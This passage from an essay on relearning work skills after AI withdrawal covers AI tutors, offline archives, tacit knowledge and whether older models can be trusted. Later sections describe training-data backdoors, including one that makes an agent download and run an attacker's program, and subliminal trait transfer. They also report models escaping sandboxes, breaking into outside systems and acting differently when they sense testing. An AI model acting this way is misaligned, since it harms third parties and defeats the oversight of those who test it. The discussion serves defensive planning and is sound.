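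Even that conclusion may be too strong. The Taiwanese study accounts for about 80% of the weight behind the result, and Hanna and colleagues judge it to have a high risk of bias. It also tested a course that combined AI with expert teaching, so it can't show that AI alone matches an expert. The result loses statistical significance if any one study is left out. On the laboratory's own scale, the AI and human groups come out equal once the 2022 trial is excluded. Students with AI tutors also reported slightly more mental effort unrelated to the operation. A surgical department with good teachers would gain little by replacing them, but the McGill results suggest that beginners without a teacher could learn something useful from an AI tutor.

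Performance on a simulator doesn't fully predict performance on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, cites older randomised trials in which simulator training improved performance in real operating theatres. It recommends simulators especially for rare emergencies, but warns that they can't fully reproduce the pressure and teamwork of surgery. The McGill students had almost no surgical experience, and most learners in the military studies were also new to their trade. None of these trials shows how much a specialised tutor would help a surgeon who had stopped operating for five years.

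### Having one ready

Investigators would probably worry less about a specialised tutor than about a chatbot, and in many cases an expert could also read and check the tutor's rules.

According to its published formulas, PACE adjusts its estimates for similar skills after a trainee demonstrates one skill. It multiplies the first skill's estimate by a similarity score and averages the result with the old estimate for the second skill. If both estimates are 90% and the similarity is 0.8, the second estimate falls to 81%, although the trainee has made no mistake. Anyone who tries a few numbers in the formulas can notice this drop and decide whether it matters, whereas a similar quirk in a large language model would be harder to find.

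Other specialised tutors are harder to inspect or depend on a network. The newer McGill tutor relies on six neural networks, which are much harder to interpret than a list of rules. PACE uses a language model to score call transcripts, so if the authorities withdrew all networked AI, a centre would need a local model or trainers to do the scoring. The Digital Tutor ran on central servers, so learners elsewhere would lose access if the network went down. Readable rules also do not guarantee that students learn only what was intended. The first McGill tutor had four sensible, clearly stated goals, but its students still picked up habits that nobody had planned.

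The main limitation is that these tutors exist only where somebody has already built one. The Digital Tutor covered one week of teaching in April 2009, four weeks a year later and seven by November 2010. The complete 16-week course was ready for its final assessment in spring 2012. A well-funded team therefore needed roughly two months to develop each week of teaching. A hospital that started building a tutor after its AI had been withdrawn would probably have retrained its staff by other means before the tutor was ready.

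Modern AI could speed up the programming if the work began before a crisis, and the finished tutor might not need that AI to run. Experts would have to check the tutor carefully, especially if the AI that helped write it later came under suspicion. They would also have to supply the lessons, and most workplaces don't have 24 people who know the job thoroughly and can teach it well.

Operators at the Yokkaichi plant could practise on the AI's existing training simulator, and engineers could build a tutor around it. The engineers would still need to record how an experienced operator reasons during a difficult night at the tower.

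## What manuals, archives and videos can and cannot teach

Few workplaces will have a specialised tutor ready when they need one, but most have manuals and old records, and some have training videos. Documents are the easiest teaching materials to trust because every reader sees the same words, and when an expert corrects a mistake, all later readers get the correction. Paper copies can also be used without power. But people can learn from these materials only what somebody managed to write down or film.

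### An offline library or a stored model

Kiwix, a project that packages websites for offline reading, offers English Wikipedia as a single file. According to Kiwix's *What is the size of Wikipedia* (2022), the full encyclopedia with pictures was 91 gigabytes (GB) that October and fit on a memory card costing less than $20. It was 46 GB without pictures, and 12 GB with only the opening section and summary box of each article, which is all that about 60% of readers need. The full version has since grown to 119 GB, by Kiwix's count.

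The 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B takes up about 15.5 GB, although Google trained the model on far more text than Wikipedia contains. The copy can be that small because it stores numbers rather than the text. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model uses them to compose each answer. It usually gets common facts right, but on rare ones it may produce a plausible guess.

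In *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quotes a plan he had described to MIT Technology Review for restarting society after a collapse. He has put a few open-weight models on a USB stick and compares the result to "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia", although a larger stick would hold Wikipedia itself.

If a nurse searches an archive for a drug it doesn't cover, the search finds nothing and the nurse knows to ask elsewhere. A model that lacks information on the drug may still give a dose. A pharmacist can find and correct mistakes in an archive, whereas a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and the next one wrongly. A pharmacist could check every page that one ward is likely to need, though nobody could check all of Wikipedia's millions of articles.

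An archive is also as accurate on a poor device as on a good one. The journalist Grace Huckins, whom Willison quotes, ran a very small model on an old iPhone and found that it constantly made things up, although the same phone could have displayed an encyclopedia article correctly.

People who worry that AI has written parts of the archive can choose an older copy. Volunteers still share editions from December 2021 and May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kiwix thinks newer editions are probably almost free of AI text, because Wikipedia's editors remove it when they suspect it. An older copy also lacks several years of corrections, which for most trades may be a bigger problem than a few AI-written sentences.

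An accountant can look up depreciation in an encyclopedia, but not how a particular firm records it. Some other archives are closer to practical work, such as iFixit's repair guides, LibreTexts textbooks and Stack Exchange, where programmers and other specialists answer questions. All three are listed on the download server of NLUUG, a Dutch computer users' group. Kiwix shrinks the pictures to save space, but acknowledges that the repair guides would be more practical with full-size ones. A plant's own manuals matter more than any of these, and only the plant can store them. The plant would also have to decide which pages to print in case the power fails, since Wikipedia's text alone would have filled 7,473 volumes of 700 pages in 2015.

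### Lasers that nobody could build from papers

Even a complete set of manuals leaves out some of what skilled people know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and store it. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. An organisation can still record unwritten knowledge while the people who have it are available. If nobody can write it down, learners must pick it up from someone who has it or rediscover it through practice.

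The best-known case is that of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one working, or had exchanged staff with such a laboratory.

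This was partly because scientists held details back. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let others do it. A manual written for teaching should leave out fewer of the details people need.

Other gaps arose without secrecy, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them and could not have said which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape by hand, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

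A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the tools. An American group decided to follow it, but first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins published his study before the group had finished, so we can't tell from his account whether a very good manual would have been enough.

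The British groups knew about lasers but had never built this one. A lapsed expert is more like someone who has already built this laser and could build another in a few days, and may be able to fill a manual's gaps from memory. Collins did not study anyone returning after years away, so his work can't show how long that advantage lasts. His findings suggest that newcomers need someone to call even when they have a thorough manual. That person may soon get too many calls, as the leading British laboratory did, becoming harder to reach as enquiries piled up.

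Recovering this kind of knowledge without such help can take a very long time. Russian physicists measured how well sapphire keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Bombs on paper and in the workshop

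Documents can still teach a lot of theory. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons tried to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design on paper but did not have to build it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's scientists had expected the hard part of building the first atomic bombs to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing a bomb seemed too simple a job. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Similarly, an accountant could learn the tax rules from a book and still struggle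 with a client's untidy records.

The US government later had to relearn part of this work. In 2000 it began refurbishing the W76 warhead, which contains a secret material code-named Fogbank that a plant in Tennessee had last made in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

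NNSA saw the danger and planned to open a new plant two years early, experiment at a small pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute. But the new plant started about a year late, and NNSA interrupted the experiments to spend the money elsewhere. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches.

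The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the trouble cost $69 million. That included $24 million to keep another plant on standby and maintain the skills of its technicians, who had no warheads to assemble.

The surviving records also misled the engineers. According to a Los Alamos article summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers reconstructed the process from those records and made Fogbank that was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the impurity. The original team had never documented the impurity's role, apparently because they did not know about it. If so, a retired employee could have described every step of the old process without knowing that the impurity mattered.

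NNSA denied having forgotten how to make FOGBANK. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the dismantled plant, the retirements and the usual difficulty of starting any complex process. A year earlier, its manager at the Tennessee site had acknowledged that it was "quite challenging to reconstitute something you haven't done in awhile" (quoted in Lewis 2008). Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole delay, however. GAO notes that the new plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly.

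Other parts of the weapons industry kept better records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores until 1989. With an archive like that, the Fogbank engineers might have needed fewer experiments. But they would have found the impurity in the records only if somebody had measured it at the time.

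### Learning from video

Videos can capture things that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of a needle. Before their one-year follow-up, Schildt and colleagues had randomly assigned the 30 medical students to learn microsurgical stitching from experienced surgeons or from videos alone. The two methods produced similar results by the end of the course, and the researchers cite three other studies of microsurgical training that found the same.

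Only 10 students in the trial were taught by surgeons and 20 by video, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two methods. The video group also seems to have lost more speed over the following year.

Video may have worked well here because the students could see many of their own mistakes, such as a dropped needle. Mistakes in a depreciation schedule can go unnoticed until the tax agency asks about them. If this explanation is right, a returning surgeon could do much of the early practice alone, but an accountant would need someone to check the work or a set of problems with answers.

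Comparisons of self-study and tutoring in school maths give mixed results. The Turkish students learned as much from books as from a chatbot's hints, while the British students learned somewhat more from a human tutor than from written hints. Neither trial involved a trade. A hospital would need to compare lapsed nurses who have a good manual with lapsed nurses who have the same manual and a tutor.

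Video might capture some of what experts can't describe. Zimmer (2026) visited Transfyr, a start-up whose scientists wear cameras on headbands and describe their experiments into microphones as they work. The company's software identifies each action. One visiting technician, Charlie Low, was well known for getting experiments to succeed. The recordings showed that she let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90 because she started her timer late. The extra time improved the result, but she didn't know she was doing it, so even a careful manual written by her would have said 90 seconds.

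Nobody has yet shown that such recordings help other people do the work. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication, told Zimmer that a fair test would track half the experiments in 50 laboratories and compare progress. Collins was optimistic about molecular biology, where scientists agree on the basics, but doubted that the method would reveal much in less settled fields. A plant could start more simply, for example by filming its experienced operators as they explain what they are looking at and what worries them.

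### A model that answers from the manual

A stored model can also help people use their documents if software first finds passages in the manual and the model then answers from them and cites them, as the University of Lethbridge's tutor does. This is most useful to learners who don't know the right term to look up. An accountant who asks why two totals differ might reach the page on depreciation differences, which a search for "totals" would probably miss.

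Either step can fail. The Lethbridge tutor sometimes missed the right page and sometimes contradicted the page it cited, and Gemma did not pass the reactor exam with handbook passages alone. Both tests were hard, and the Lethbridge questions were meant to expose faults, so neither test shows how often such a system would be wrong in ordinary use.

A hospital could estimate its own error rate by having an expert check the answers to a random sample of real questions. Even if the expert found no errors in 200 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. If 50 nurses each asked ten questions a day, that would mean up to seven or eight wrong answers a day.

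For a drug dose or a valve limit, the safest arrangement is to use the model as a search tool that shows only the passage from the manual. A nurse looking up a dose then reads text that a pharmacist has checked. The search could still return a page about the wrong drug, but the nurse would have a chance to notice. For a general explanation, where a mistake does less immediate harm, the model could answer in its own words beside the passage.

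Even the best model can't find knowledge that nobody recorded, and neither can a reader. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* makes this point about know-how that survives only in people's memories.

### Manuals for a workplace that has changed

Accurate documents can also become wrong as the work changes. When NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, it tested the design against requirements from the 1960s. To meet one of them, it tried and failed to develop a new material, which added $11 million to the cost. According to GAO, the military no longer needed that requirement but took years to say so and then to change it.

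AI could make manuals go out of date much faster. The program at Yokkaichi adjusts the same two valves that operators used to, so their old instructions may still be usable. If an AI redesigned the tower's pipes, the instructions would no longer match the tower. Similarly, a programmer might return to code that an AI had rewritten dozens of times since a person last read it.

The AI could easily write new documentation after each change. But if the authorities later stopped trusting the AI, they would have reason to doubt its manuals too. A person would therefore need to check the documentation while the AI was still in use, which would take up some of the time the AI saved. Most organisations would probably do this only for work they could not let stop.

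The cases above suggest which records would be worth that effort:

| Record to keep | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A list of everything the software does | Accountants did not know that anyone had to allocate depreciation differences |
| Every change to equipment, code or requirements, with the date and reason | Engineers tested the B61 against a requirement that no longer applied |
| Which measurements must be exact and which can vary | A laboratory struggled to machine electrodes that others filed by hand |
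| Samples and chemical analyses of materials | Engineers removed an impurity that Fogbank needed |
| Film of skilled people at work, with their commentary | Low did not know that her timing differed from the protocol |

A manager could look for gaps in the records by giving them to someone who hasn't done the job for a year and having that person try it on a simulator or on old cases. Each question they have to ask a colleague points to something missing, as the American group's phone call about the laser did. The manager would need to start while some staff could still answer the questions, and repeat the test whenever the AI changed the job substantially.

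## Whether an older model can be trusted to teach

Nobody can check all of a language model's lessons beforehand, as an expert could with a manual, so a hospital needs another reason to trust the model. The proposal relies on the model's age. Suppose the authorities withdraw a system from 2028, and the hospital has a copy of Gemma 4 from 2026. Google finished Gemma two years before the newer system, so that system can't have influenced it. Many people have since used Gemma and had a chance to find its faults. Gemma is also probably too weak to deceive learners for long without somebody noticing.

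AI companies reason about their own models in a similar way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning a general tendency to pursue goals their makers never intended. The argument is based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the view that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that these abilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow. Both worries are smaller for a two-year-old model, because it is weaker and researchers have had longer to study it.

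An AI tutor can teach badly without intending to deceive, and being older offers little protection against this. It may make ordinary mistakes, and small older models tend to make more of them. Somebody may also have planted a flaw in its original training data, altered its stored files, or retrained it on text from a newer system.

An older model probably learned from much of the same text as a newer model from the same company, and by similar methods. Until investigators know what went wrong with the newer model, they can't rule out the same fault in the older one. A hospital, for example, would have better grounds for trusting an older model from a different company.

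### Flaws planted in the training data

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can post, so an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

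Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish would alarm a learner more than mislead them, but poisoned training data can also produce more harmful behavior. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned up to 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three small models, then used clean data to train the models to type commands on a user's computer. When a folder path contained the word "anthropic", the planted response was to download and run a program from the attacker's address.

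The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, gave this response at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never gave it, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair that mentioned the command in passing.

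In a tutor, the trigger could be the name of a type of valve and the response a wrong pressure limit. Nobody has shown that this would work. Both teams planted one short, fixed behaviour, and a whole course of subtly bad lessons would probably be harder to plant. Hu and colleagues' highest dose was about 100 million tokens, far more than one person could write by hand, but the attack still worked occasionally at about 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels.

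People have had more time to discover a backdoor in an older model, but they will find it only if somebody happens to use the trigger. Later training on clean text may not remove the backdoor. Such training slowly weakened a backdoor that made one of Souly and colleagues' models switch from English to German, but it hardly affected the one Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model.

### Retraining on a newer model's text

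Hwang and colleagues improved Gemma's results on the reactor exam by training it on explanations from Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemini later became the distrusted system, the retrained Gemma would no longer count as an older model for this purpose, because Gemini wrote some of its training data. An engineer could read all the explanations and correct the errors, but research on subliminal learning suggests this might not be enough.

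In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to that trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment. They told one copy of a model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any list that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it often named the one the first copy had been told to love.

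The effect varied with the model and the preference. One Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians after training on numbers from a copy that was told to love him, compared with 0.06% for a copy trained on ordinary lists. Training on numbers from copies told to love elephants, dogs or tigers made the same model less likely to name that animal. Mistral's Ministral model hardly changed.

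Teaching materials are more like the text that Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They asked a model that favoured a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary passages, then trained another model on the paraphrases. This raised the second model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the passages expressed dislike of it. A plant might similarly ask a newer model to simplify its manuals, then train a tutor on the new versions. An engineer who compared them with the originals might find nothing wrong.

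Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect comes from LoRA, a method that retrains a model with less computing power by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions before each question. After training on numbers from a copy that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 13% of its answers, not far above the 9% before training.

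This is less reassuring for a plant than it sounds. A plant would probably use LoRA, because retraining all of a 31-billion-parameter model takes several times as much memory as running it. Its tutor would probably also begin every lesson with the instructions used in training. Nief and colleagues could study only small open-weight models, whereas the original researchers had found strong, consistent effects using OpenAI's retraining service. OpenAI has not published how that service works.

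A better reason not to worry is that these experiments mostly used two copies of the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) leaves transfer between different models to future work, so its results can't show that Gemini could pass a hidden trait to Gemma. But in 75% of its comparisons, the trait given to the first copy increased less in the second copy than some other trait did. For instance, a copy that loved emerald could make the second one favour green. Testing a tutor only for a suspected trait could therefore miss a related one.

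*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) greatly reduced the effect by keeping the model close to its original state early in retraining, while the model still learned much of the intended material. A plant could also avoid the problem by leaving the older model unchanged and giving it passages from the handbook. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, that approach would have scored 11 to 14 points lower on the reactor exam than retraining.

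### Older models that behaved worse

Companies try to fix each model's faults in the next, so a newer model may be safer. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) describes it as less prone than earlier models to leave its sandbox, a closed-off test environment. That result comes from Anthropic's own controlled tests.

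The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5, one of the earlier models, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the still older Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, after testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. If the authorities withdrew Mythos 5.2, a hospital that went back to Mythos 5 might be using a model that behaves worse.

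The improvement in newer models may be smaller than Anthropic's tests suggest, because these models more often recognise when they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits, this awareness seems to have influenced some of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Test results for older models are therefore probably easier to interpret, even when they look worse.

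These incidents involved models that could act on computers, but a tutor that can only produce text on a disconnected machine can't break into anything. The danger is that it will teach something false, which the sandbox tests did not measure. A hospital should therefore choose a tutor by how well it has taught in tests like *StudentBench*, and use age only to rule out models that the distrusted system could have influenced.

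### Whether learners would notice

Claude Fable 5 briefly gave some users deliberately weakened help without telling them. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it disclosed in one passage of a 319-page safety document that hidden safeguards would make answers less effective when people asked for help building advanced AI models. For other restricted subjects, such as biology, Anthropic openly routed questions to a weaker model. It expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the limits visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

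The critics learned about the limits from Anthropic's document. They had used the model for only a few hours, so nobody can tell whether they would eventually have noticed the weaker answers. A nurse relearning drug calculations would be less likely to notice, because a vague answer looks much the same whether the tutor is withholding information or lacks it.

How a company can limit a model matters when choosing between a hosted model and a stored copy. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic document that lists three methods: changing the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers, and light retraining. A company can use all three on its own servers without changing the model's name, but it can't use them on a copy that a hospital has downloaded and stored. That copy still keeps any limits built in before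 the download.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a hidden slant over a longer period. In the trial, researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

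Compared with people who used the normal version, people who used the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it and used it just as much. A few complaints about a tutor might therefore be worth investigating even if most staff are happy with it.

The small effect on opinion is weak evidence that a slanted tutor would do little harm. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who were meant to hear its arguments never did. A tutor, by contrast, discusses its subject in every lesson. Learners also come to a tutor for instructions, and a newcomer has no existing opinion about the right valve setting to defend.

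Another part of the same project was closer to a lesson. The researchers gave people an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Their views moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of people who got a balanced account. This was about five times the effect of the eight weeks. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10 SD.

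These were opinions, whereas people who are taught a skill incorrectly can discover the mistake when they use it at work. But they may not notice a wrong step in an emergency procedure until there is an emergency, and their own confidence is a poor guide, as it was for the Turkish students.

### Checking the files

A hospital can detect changes to a stored model by keeping a hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns Gemma's 15.5 gigabytes into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Before using the model, the hospital recalculates the hash and compares it with the original hash. The hospital should keep the original hash on paper, locked away, because an intruder who can replace the model could also replace a hash stored on the same machine.

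The model's teaching instructions and the software that runs it also need fingerprints. Otherwise, an intruder could leave the model unchanged but add an instruction to double every dose.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the model hasn't changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, so it matters when the hospital made its copy. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main public store of open-weight models, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) attributes the attack to a model that OpenAI was testing.

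Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no altered software does not show that the intruder could not have altered any. If a hospital waited until 2028 to download a model from 2026, it would depend on how well the store had protected its files until then. It could avoid this by downloading the model in 2026 and keeping the file's fingerprint on paper.

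Hugging Face gives similar advice for a different reason. It now recommends having a capable model checked and ready before an incident. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the material looked like an attack, so they had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. Similar safeguards might also refuse some questions that trainees at a chemical plant ask about toxic gases.

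The hospital must also make sure that its first copy is genuine, and a digital signature can help. The maker calculates the file's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

That belief is now in doubt for some methods. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both will move their own systems to newer, post-quantum standards by mid-2027. The weaknesses don't affect those standards, which government agencies chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected methods, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for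 new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. A hospital therefore can't tell whether the signature on its model uses an affected method.

Fingerprints are probably safer. One of the post-quantum signature standards is built from functions such as SHA-256, so a serious weakness in those functions would probably affect the standard too. A sensible precaution is to check the maker's signature now and record the fingerprint on paper. Anyone who forges a signature later would still have to produce a file that matches the recorded fingerprint.

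Two or three copies on unplugged drives in different buildings would protect against fire and theft as well as tampering. Drives can fail in storage, so someone should recalculate the fingerprints every year and replace any copy that no longer matches.

### Checking the teaching

None of this reveals a mistake or a backdoor that was in the model from the start. For that, people have to examine what the tutor teaches, and each way of doing so has gaps:

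| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking another maker's model the same questions | Mistakes that only one of the models makes | Mistakes that both learned from the same text |
| Expert review of a sample of lessons | Common mistakes | Faults that appear only after a rare trigger |
| Unaided tests on real equipment | Bad teaching, whatever its cause | Anything the test leaves out |

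Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and the plant's own manual. The models' mistakes are related because their makers draw on much of the same public text. The same 250 poisoned documents could even end up in several companies' training data. If the mistakes were unrelated, two models that each get 5% of questions wrong would both be wrong on only about one question in 400, and they would seldom give the same wrong answer. An expert could then concentrate on the questions where they disagree.

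Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots by sending them the same questions over time, since a hidden slant has to appear in the answers. A hospital can already tell whether a stored model has changed by checking its fingerprint, but with a hosted model it could ask the same few hundred questions every week and compare the replies with approved answers.

Expert review works well for common mistakes but badly for backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger comes up in one lesson out of 1,000, an expert who reads 200 randomly chosen lessons has only about an 18% chance of seeing it. With 50 learners each taking one lesson a day, the trigger would come up about every 20 days.

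For the most dangerous steps, the hospital could have the older model write the lessons before a crisis, get an expert to check every line, and store the text. Learners would then read fixed lessons, much like the quiz questions the University of Lethbridge prepared, instead of asking a live tutor. They couldn't ask follow-up questions, but a hidden trigger in the model could no longer change what they read.

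Tests on real equipment catch bad teaching whether it comes from an error, a backdoor or an altered file. A plant could train three or four operators first and have someone who has never used the tutor watch them run the tower, ready to step in. Another small group could learn from the manual alone, so that the plant could spot any habit that appeared only among the tutor's learners. McGill's AI tutor left students slower at removing a tumour, and a test that counted only damage to healthy tissue would have missed this. The plant's test should therefore measure speed as well as errors. It should also include rare faults, using a simulator when the real ones would be too dangerous.

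### Who keeps the old models

Only the maker of a closed model has its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The company says it still retires old models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in line with their number.

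A company may keep a retired model's files without letting people use the model. As an exception, Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3, a March 2024 model it retired in January 2026, to paying users and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it isn't promising to do the same for every model.

Access to old hosted models can also shrink without a crisis. When van der Weijden and colleagues tried to repeat the subliminal learning experiments, they could not use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the service for retraining it had closed. A school or hospital whose tutor relied on that service would have needed another way to update the tutor.

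In a partial withdrawal, Anthropic could probably bring back an old model within days or weeks if it had the computers and the authorities agreed. The authorities might well refuse if the distrusted system was also Anthropic's, particularly if it had been able to reach the stored files. Anthropic could prepare by giving fingerprints of its old weights to an outside body, such as a government institute, which would not have to hold the models themselves. In a general withdrawal, hosted models would be unavailable no matter who had kept the files.

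Anyone may keep a copy of an open-weight model if the licence allows it, so access doesn't depend on one company. But many copies will be on ordinary computers connected to the internet, with no record of when they were made. A hospital association or national library could store a few well-tested models offline, with dated fingerprints, and lend copies to members who hadn't kept their own. It would need to do this before anyone had reason to distrust the systems then in use.

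## What happens when people lose access to AI

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 had been released to the public three days earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

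Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm. A hospital that relied on it would have had less than five hours to prepare. Anthropic's other models kept running, and users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

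The US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was worried about misuse. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. Anthropic trained a new filter against the researchers' technique, the government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The restored model was more restricted and passed some routine coding requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the shutdown the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model, although Italy had blocked ChatGPT within its borders in 2023.

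### Developers carried on with an older model

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how the suspension affected 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. During those days, they credited Fable 5 in 82% of the code changes they proposed with Claude's help on GitHub, a code-sharing site. During the suspension, they credited Fable 5 in under 1% and Opus 4.8 in about 75%. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a widely used coding test.

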